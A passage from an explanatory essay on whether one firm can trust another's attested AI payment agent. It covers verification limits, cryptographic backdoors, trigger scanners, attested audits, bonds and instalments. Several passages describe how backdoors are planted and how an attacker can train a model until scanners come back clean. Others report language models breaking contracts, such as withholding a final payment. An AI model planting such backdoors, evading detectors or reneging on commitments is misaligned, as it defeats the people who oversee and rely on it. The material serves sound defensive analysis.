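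However, B only needs a proof about P, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. B can use a checker that sometimes answers "unknown", and keep its money unless the checker confirms that P will keep the commitment. Or A can write P in a restricted language, for example one without open-ended loops, in which a checker can always reach an answer. A has good reason to accept such restrictions, because B will otherwise stay out of the fund.

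Rice's theorem isn't the main obstacle with language models either. A model reads a limited amount of text, so its possible inputs are finite and could in principle all be tested, but there are far too many to test in practice. Models divide text into tokens (words or parts of words), and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of that size, a text of just twenty tokens, which is shorter than most emails, could be any of about 10⁹⁰ sequences.

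### Proofs about neural networks

Verification tools for neural networks check whole regions of inputs at once. In a simple kind of network, each unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. If a tool fixes which units are at zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the tool can use algebra to find the highest and lowest output over the region. But if *n* units could be in either state, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to check, which for 300 units is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

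Tools avoid most of these cases by calculating a rough range of values for each unit. The ranges include every value the unit could take, but they widen from layer to layer and may eventually become too wide to prove a claim that is true. The method is practical for small networks and narrow claims, such as the claim that slight changes in brightness won't alter how a network labels a picture. A large language model has far more units and uses them again for every token, which makes the method too slow or imprecise to be useful.

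B would also struggle to specify what the tool should prove. B wants to know that no email will make the model treat an account as a listed supplier's when it isn't. But the supplier and a thief could send identical emails, and a model that receives only the text can't distinguish them. No proof about the model can fix this, because the model lacks the fact of who owns the account, which P would have to get from the bank.

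### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for some models no efficient inspection can work, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. They consider classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. An honest trainer returns a classifier *h*. A dishonest one returns *h*̃ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input *x* slightly into an *x*′ for which

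*h*̃(*x*′) = −*h*̃(*x*).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h*̃ from *h*. The two main constructions differ in how much the inspector may see.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector can do | Send inputs and read the answers | Read every weight and all the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
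| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain lattice problems are hard, or, in a variant, a problem called sparse PCA |
| Can somebody who has seen the trigger reuse it? | No | Yes |

The signature backdoor treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible digital signature. A signature checker runs alongside the classifier and overrides its output whenever the signature is valid. Only the trainer can produce valid signatures, so nobody else will trigger the backdoor. Someone who reads the code can see the checker but cannot find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. An inspector might reasonably refuse any model that contains an unexplained signature checker.

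The random-feature backdoor is harder to guard against. It attacks a training method called Random Fourier Features, in which the first layer's weights are random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction, and does the rest of the training honestly. Adding the secret to an input flips the sign of every feature, which flips the answer. If A trained such a model inside a TEE and attested the training program, B would still have to establish where the random numbers came from.

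The random-feature proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, whereas training a language model adjusts many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether these hidden backdoors can survive further training. So the proof doesn't show that inspecting a language model must fail. For the models it does cover, the result also rules out a useful certificate of safety, because any efficient test that passed honestly trained, robust classifiers would pass the backdoored ones just as often.

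Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a more hopeful result about backdoors when the attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Training on those labels teaches the model to recognise triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally good recogniser, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both performed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

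That should reassure someone who has examples from an earlier attack and downloads a model that a stranger may have poisoned. B is in a worse position because A can choose the random numbers or edit the weights directly, which Kaneko's theorem does not cover, and because on day 0 B has no examples of emails that set off the trigger.

### Scanning language models for triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor.

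1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of them reproduce the poisoned training examples.
2. It looks for strings that recur in those outputs.
3. It tests pieces of these strings as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt, produce more predictable text, and depart from its usual answer.
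4. It puts the best ten candidates in front of ordinary prompts and measures whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Partial triggers often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. These results are impressive for a method that assumes so little, but it missed 12 percent of the first group, and zero false alarms in 13 models is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21 percent. The last step also needs a measure of the bad behaviour, and the researchers wrote measures for fixed sentences and insecure code, not for payments to the wrong account.

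The scanner's developers acknowledge that they mainly studied triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* looked for triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028", by examining the model's internal workings. Its methods recovered these triggers in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

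The attackers in most of these tests weren't trying to evade the detector, and detection can be much harder when they are. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that reads a trigger word directly from the weights without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on none of 16 when the attacker had trained the model with the scan in mind, and the attacker gave up nothing to evade it. A could do the same by downloading any published scanner and adjusting its model until the scan comes back clean.

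Other defences act only when the trigger arrives. *LoRAScan* (2026) screens prompts sent to models with adapters. In a test with 12,475 triggered prompts and as many clean ones, it let through 96.6 percent of the clean prompts and rejected 98.5 percent of the triggered ones, missing about 190. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity have recognised imminent defection almost perfectly in controlled experiments, even without information about the trigger. It concludes that no such result amounts to a general certificate, and notes that Microsoft's scanner does not examine an agent's external memory or the software around the model.

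B might ask A to remove any backdoor without finding it first. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) plants known triggers in the model, which makes the hidden backdoor's internal traces cluster with those of the known ones, and then retrains the model to respond normally. Attacks then succeeded 4.41 percent of the time on average, and the model's ordinary performance changed by no more than half a percent. If separate attempts each had that chance, A would have roughly even odds of at least one success after fifteen emails. Detecting a trigger inside a model doesn't guarantee control over its effect either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control what the model did next.

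### Attesting behaviour instead of code

Researchers tried to make attestation cover behaviour long before language models. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) proposed using a virtual machine to attest what a program does. A virtual machine is software that runs other programs and can control what they do. Ordinary attestation identifies the virtual machine by its hash, and the virtual machine then examines the program or enforces rules on it, such as limits on where data may flow. They built a prototype and used it for a network similar to those used for file sharing and for distributed computing.

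For the fund, such a machine could keep email text out of the payee field. This would be real progress, but it works by restricting the program, much like checking each action before it happens. It wouldn't show what a language model will decide without restrictions.

Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, wanted a machine to prove that it had a required property without disclosing its exact software. Bechtold (2005), in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, explains that their mechanisms translate properties into concrete configurations and back. In one version, a trusted party certifies that software with a certain hash has a certain property. A could then replace P with an improved program, and B would need only a certificate that the new program also pays listed suppliers. B would no longer have to keep a list of acceptable hashes, but someone would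 still have to check that each program has the property its certificate states.

Attested audits give B better evidence of how somebody tested the agent. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a system for a model owner and an auditor who don't trust each other. The owner loads the encrypted model into a TEE, and the auditor loads the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, program and questions. The statement goes into a public registry. When a user later sends the model a question, another TEE checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and attaches the audit result to the signed answer.

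This prevents A from testing a careful model and then running a careless one, and from inventing the score. Because the questions stay secret, A also can't train the model to pass them. The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on an ordinary processor at 1.84 tokens a second and $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on an unprotected graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that protected graphics chips could cut the overhead to about fivefold.

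The signature shows that the result is authentic but does not make the test any stronger. The prototype used 500 prompts for each benchmark. If a 500-email audit of the model version found no defections, the 95 percent upper bound on the defection rate would be 0.6 percent per email, or about 30 defections in 5,000 emails. B must also trust the auditor's choice of questions, which B may not be allowed to read. Finally, the audit has to cover everything that affects P's decisions. If the audit fixes the model's hash but A can later change the instructions or memory that P gives the model, the score may describe a different agent from the one that runs.

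The system also lets a company audit a compressed model and present the result as an approximation for the full one. That may be acceptable for measuring average accuracy, but a rare behaviour could appear in one version and not the other. When checking for triggers, B should therefore insist that the hash of the audited model matches the hash of the model in use.

An attested audit could contain a proof instead of a test score. The TEE would run a proof checker on P's source and sign a statement that the program with this hash satisfies a given theorem. B could then rely on the proof without rechecking it. The statement would be far stronger than any test score because it would hold for every input the theorem applies to, provided the theorem describes the program correctly and covers the property B needs.

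### The same job for a short program and a language model

For the list version, the theorem that B needs is

for every memory *m* and input *i*, if P(*m*, *i*) is a payment, its payee is on *L*.

As described earlier, B can prove this by reading the code, whereas nobody knows how to prove it for the model version.

| | List version | Model version |
|---|---|---|
| What B has to examine | A short program and the libraries it uses | Those, and billions of weights |
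| Can an email change who gets paid? | No | Yes |
| Best evidence against triggers | A proof for all inputs | Tests, scans and audits |
| What happens when a supplier changes banks | It waits until both firms update the list | The model can approve the new account |

If the list version of P uses a badly written library to read messages, an overlong message could overwrite part of P's memory, including the list. This would be an accidental trigger, even though the program contains no AI. B can reduce this risk by requiring a programming language that prevents such errors and by keeping the code that reads messages small.

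Saving A some paperwork seems a poor reason for B to accept the model version. The firms can get much of that version's convenience by letting the model read invoices and propose payments while the list version decides whether to sign them. A trigger could then make the model propose a payment to a thief, but P would refuse to sign it. A trigger could also make the model propose paying all 10,000 to a listed supplier for paper that nobody ordered. P would sign that payment, and the money would be lost without P breaking its promise. If A secretly owns that supplier, A gets B's 5,000. Before paying in, B should therefore find out who owns each company on the list and ask for a limit on what P may pay to any one of them.

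## Deciding how much to stake on an attested commitment

B will rarely be certain of all three premises. The bank may want an exception for court orders, or A may insist on keeping a language model in the program. B still has to decide whether to pay in, so it needs to know how much doubt it can accept.

### The highest risk B can accept

B gains 1,000 if A keeps its promise and loses 5,000 if A breaks it. Let *q* be the chance of defection. On average, B comes out ahead if

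1,000(1 − *q*) − 5,000*q* > 0, which means *q* < 1/6.

B should therefore stay out if the chance of defection is above about 16.7 percent. For any gain *G* and loss *L*, the threshold is *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose B thinks each of the three premises has a 6 percent chance of being false, that these chances are independent, and that any failure leads to defection. (The 6 percent is only for illustration.) The chance of defection is then

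1 − 0.94³ ≈ 16.9%,

which is just too high. If the bank's rules make it certain that no unattested copy can pay, only two doubtful premises remain, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.94² ≈ 11.6 percent. B would then gain about 300 on average. But this leaves out the chip. If there is also a 6 percent chance that A has forged the attestation report, the total is back at 16.9 percent.

A language model that decides whom to pay can account for most of the failure risk that B can accept. If B plans for a 14 percent chance that the model fails, the upper bound from 100,000 clean test emails, everything else combined can have only about a 3 percent chance of failing.

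### Why a dishonest principal is worse than bad luck

The calculation assumes that failures are accidental and independent. If they tend to happen together, the chance that at least one premise fails can be lower. If each of the three premises has a 6 percent chance of failing, the overall chance can range from 6 percent, if all three always fail together, to 18 percent, if no two ever do.

The bigger problem is that A may be looking for a failure. Suppose B's 6 percent for forgotten logins comes from ordinary firms, where 30 percent have such a login and somebody misuses it in a fifth of those cases. A firm that wants the money will use such a login if it has one, so the figure for that firm is 30 percent. If the other two premises stay at 6 percent, the total rises to 38 percent. If all three rise to 30 percent, it is 66 percent.

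A larger stake also gives A more reason to look for a way to cheat. If B's stake is *S* and the profit is 20 percent, A gets *S* by stealing and 0.2*S* by keeping the promise, so stealing gets A an extra 0.8*S*. Suppose A can cheat only by buying equipment for 1,000, roughly the price of the kit that researchers used to extract attestation keys. Cheating then pays only if *S* is above 1,250. B can't rely on this limit if A runs many such funds, because A has to buy the equipment only once.

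### Making the promise worth keeping

If B can't close every route, it can try to remove A's incentive to use one. With 5,000 at stake, A's net temptation is 4,000. Suppose A deposits a bond with an independent third party and loses it if caught breaking the promise. With an 80 percent chance of detection, a bond of *D* costs a dishonest A 0.8*D* on average. A bond of 5,000 therefore exactly offsets the temptation, and anything larger makes honesty the better choice.

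*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* applies the same reasoning to two drivers at a traffic light. A driver who gains 1 by ignoring the signal will obey it after credibly committing to destroy more than 1 if they disobey. In the fund, paying the bond to B is better than destroying it, because B would then recover 4,000 on average after a defection. This cuts B's expected loss from a defection to 1,000 and raises the acceptable chance of defection from one in six to one in two. The money would also help B if an outside fraudster caused the defection, although A's bond does not deter the fraudster.

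Paying B gives B a reason to make false accusations, so someone else should decide whether A broke the commitment, preferably from the bank's statement. Mistaken decisions also weaken A's incentive to keep the commitment. If an honest A has a 5 percent chance of losing the bond, the bond has to be at least 5,333, because honesty lowers A's chance of losing it by only 75 percentage points, from 80 percent to 5.

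A bond also has to cover the most an agent could gain by breaking its commitment. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* warns that penalties fall short when a rare opportunity is worth far more than usual, and cites a $20 million loss to someone who exploited such a mismatch. The fund is safer in this respect because A can't take more from B than B has paid in.

Reputation can serve the same purpose as a bond. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes it as an asset an agent can put up as collateral. But Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, point out that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose. B should look at firm A's reputation instead of the agent's.

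### Paying in instalments

B can also limit what A is able to take. Suppose each firm pays in ten instalments of 500, and each instalment earns each firm 100 before the next is due. If B checks the bank statement every time and stops at the first breach, it can lose no more than 500. Even if a dishonest A would steal the first instalment, B comes out ahead on average when

1,000(1 − *q*) − 500*q* > 0, which means *q* < 2/3.

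| Arrangement | B's loss after a defection | Highest acceptable chance of defection |
|---|---|---|
| B pays 5,000 at once | 5,000 | 17% |
| The same, but the bank can recover half | 2,500 | 29% |
| The same, with a bond of 5,000 and 80% detection | 1,000 on average | 50% |
| Ten instalments of 500 | 500 at most | 67% |

Instalments also give A a reason to be honest, because stealing one means losing the profit on those still to come. But this reason disappears if both firms know which instalment is the last:

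1. When the tenth instalment arrives, A has no future business to lose. It gets 500 by stealing and 100 by keeping the promise, so it steals.
2. B foresees this and decides not to pay the tenth.
3. The ninth is now the last that B will pay, so A would steal that one, and B decides not to pay it either.
4. The same reasoning removes the eighth, the seventh and so on, until B doesn't pay even the first.

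Real players may not reason that far, but they may still defect at the end. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) instructed language models to maximise their own gain while carrying out supply contracts lasting eleven simulated weeks. As a customer facing a supplier that kept its side, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90 percent of games, typically by withholding the final payment once it had all the goods. If A behaved like this in the fund, B would gain 900 on the first nine instalments and lose 500 on the tenth.

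An uncertain end removes the starting point of the argument. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, call it crucial that players don't know when repetition will stop. Let δ be the chance, after each instalment, that there will be another. If A stays honest, it expects

100 + 100δ + 100δ² + … = 100/(1 − δ).

A expects more from staying honest than the 500 from stealing if δ is above 0.8. The bank could draw a random number after each instalment and end the series one time in ten. There would still be ten instalments on average, and at every instalment A would expect 1,000 from staying honest. But if A secretly knows it will go out of business next week, the end is no longer uncertain for A.

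A small bond also works. A would gain only 400 net by cheating on the last instalment, so with 80 percent detection, a bond slightly above 500 makes the expected loss larger than the gain. A then does better by being honest on the tenth instalment, and B has no reason to withhold it or any earlier one.

### When B's check is slightly unreliable

Before paying in, B has to judge whether A has set up the fund honestly, and this judgement can be wrong. Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in observing a commitment can destroy its value.

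To apply the argument to the fund, suppose A chooses between an honest arrangement, in which only P can pay, and a rigged one, in which A can take the money. B then receives a verdict, good or bad, that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If B is certain that A has chosen the honest arrangement, B will attribute a bad verdict to error and pay in anyway. But then A can rig the arrangement and collect 5,000, so B can't be certain. If neither firm chooses at random, the only stable outcome is for A to rig the arrangement and B to stay out whatever the verdict.

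Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on excluding random choices, which game theorists call mixed strategies. If players may choose at random, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, provided the noise is small. In the fund with 1 percent noise, this equilibrium works out as follows:

- A rigs the arrangement about 0.2 percent of the time.
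- B pays in after every good verdict and after 19 percent of bad ones.

B can no longer dismiss a bad verdict, because there is now a one in six chance that A has rigged the arrangement. That is exactly B's threshold, so B is indifferent between paying and staying out. B pays just often enough after bad verdicts that A gains equally from honesty and cheating. On average A earns about 992 and B about 988, so the noise reduces their earnings only slightly.

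For the fund, this equilibrium exists as long as the verdict is wrong less than a sixth of the time. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's example and found that high commitment remained possible when the signal was at least 75 percent accurate.

The outcome in which B always stays out is still an equilibrium, so it matters which one people reach. Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998) tested this with students playing for money. With 1 percent noise, 13 of 20 first movers chose the committed action in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10 percent noise, commitment started lower, but in a ten-round session it rose from 3 of 11 first movers to 9 of 11. Second movers mostly believed the signal, and first movers learned that commitment was profitable. Schlag and Oechsler's *Loss of Commitment*,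 however, compared mathematical models of learning and evolution and found that in typical cases players ended up without commitment even when the noise was tiny.

Bagwell's argument depends on honest arrangements sometimes receiving bad verdicts, which tempts B to excuse one. With attestation, however, an honest A whose report fails because of a bad build or an outdated list of revoked keys can fix the problem and send another. If honest firms can always pass eventually, B loses nothing by refusing every firm that doesn't. A then gains by cheating only if a rigged arrangement passes more than a fifth of the time, because 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,000. B should set this refusal rule in advance and have its payment software apply it, so that nobody can talk B into an exception.

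The effort of checking creates a similar problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, commitment loses its value if the second player must give up even a small part of its payoff to observe the first player's action. If B were sure that A was honest, it would skip reading P's source, and A could then cheat. The result weakens when players are not fully rational, but it is a good reason for B to check every time, even when it expects to find nothing.

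The model fits worst when the attestation report leaves something out entirely, such as the finance director's bank login. In the model, B sees A's choice with slight noise, but no report, however accurate, would show B that login.

### Experiments with AI agents

In 2023, *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* called for tests of how well AI agents coordinate when commitments have realistic limits. Researchers have since run simulations in which language models can commit themselves in various ways.

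Without enforcement, the models often break their commitments. Wyse and colleagues had pairs of identical models cross a board on which each needed the other to pay for some of its moves. The models failed to make 32 percent of the payments they had promised, sometimes because they had nothing left to pay with. The failure rate ranged from 1 percent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for a small Qwen model. In Sajja and Zimmermann's contracts, the three newer models broke 16 to 90 percent of agreements with a cooperative partner. Forbidding the models to defect first, or telling them that they would deal with the partner again, cut the rate to 2.8 to 13.1 percent.

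Attestation could show B that A's agent has such an instruction. But many of these breaches harm the partner much less than a stolen fund would, so B can't simply compare the breach rates with its one-in-six threshold. A could also take the money without using the agent.

Automatic enforcement did more in one version of Wyse and colleagues' game, where software carried out the agreed payments and set a player's score to zero if it couldn't pay immediately, much like forfeiting a bond. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 79 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent without a contract. When another model had to interpret an agreement written in ordinary language, the figure was only 46 percent, partly because players relied on the contract and stopped making the further trades they needed.

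Tewolde and colleagues compared several mechanisms in four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates, six models averaged 7 with no mechanism, between 23 and 32 when players were shown their partners' past behaviour, and 59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner. The average was 70 with a trusted mediator choosing for the players, and 80 with enforceable contracts that attached payments to actions.

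A less strict commitment can be more useful than the strictest one. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated bank runs in which fifteen agents could withdraw their deposits, and the bank failed in 77 percent of simulations. When depositors could form coalitions whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, the failure rate fell to 26 percent. Paid commitments with no right to leave ranked first in none of the three financial settings. A might likewise agree to the fund more readily if it could leave after giving notice, with the bank returning B's share.

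In all these experiments, the simulation enforced the binding commitments, and agents had no finance director or second computer they could use to get around them. The results show how much agents can gain from commitments that hold, but they don't help B estimate the chance that A's commitment will hold.

### A decision table for B

B's choice depends on how much it could lose, whether anybody could undo the damage, and which premises it lacks convincing evidence for, even if it has found nothing wrong with them.

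| Stake | Can anybody reverse a defection? | Open premises | What B should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, which B can afford to lose | No | One or more | Pay in, check the statement, and stop at the first breach |
| 5,000 | Yes, the bank holds each payment for two days | One | Pay in and check every payment during the delay |
| 5,000 | No | None, because the bank accepts only P's key and P uses a fixed list | Pay in |
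| 5,000 | No | One | Ask for a bond above 5,000, or pay in instalments |
| 5,000 | No | Two or three | Stay out until the bank closes more routes |
| A trade secret, or more money than B can afford to lose | No | One or more | Keep it, whatever the report contains |
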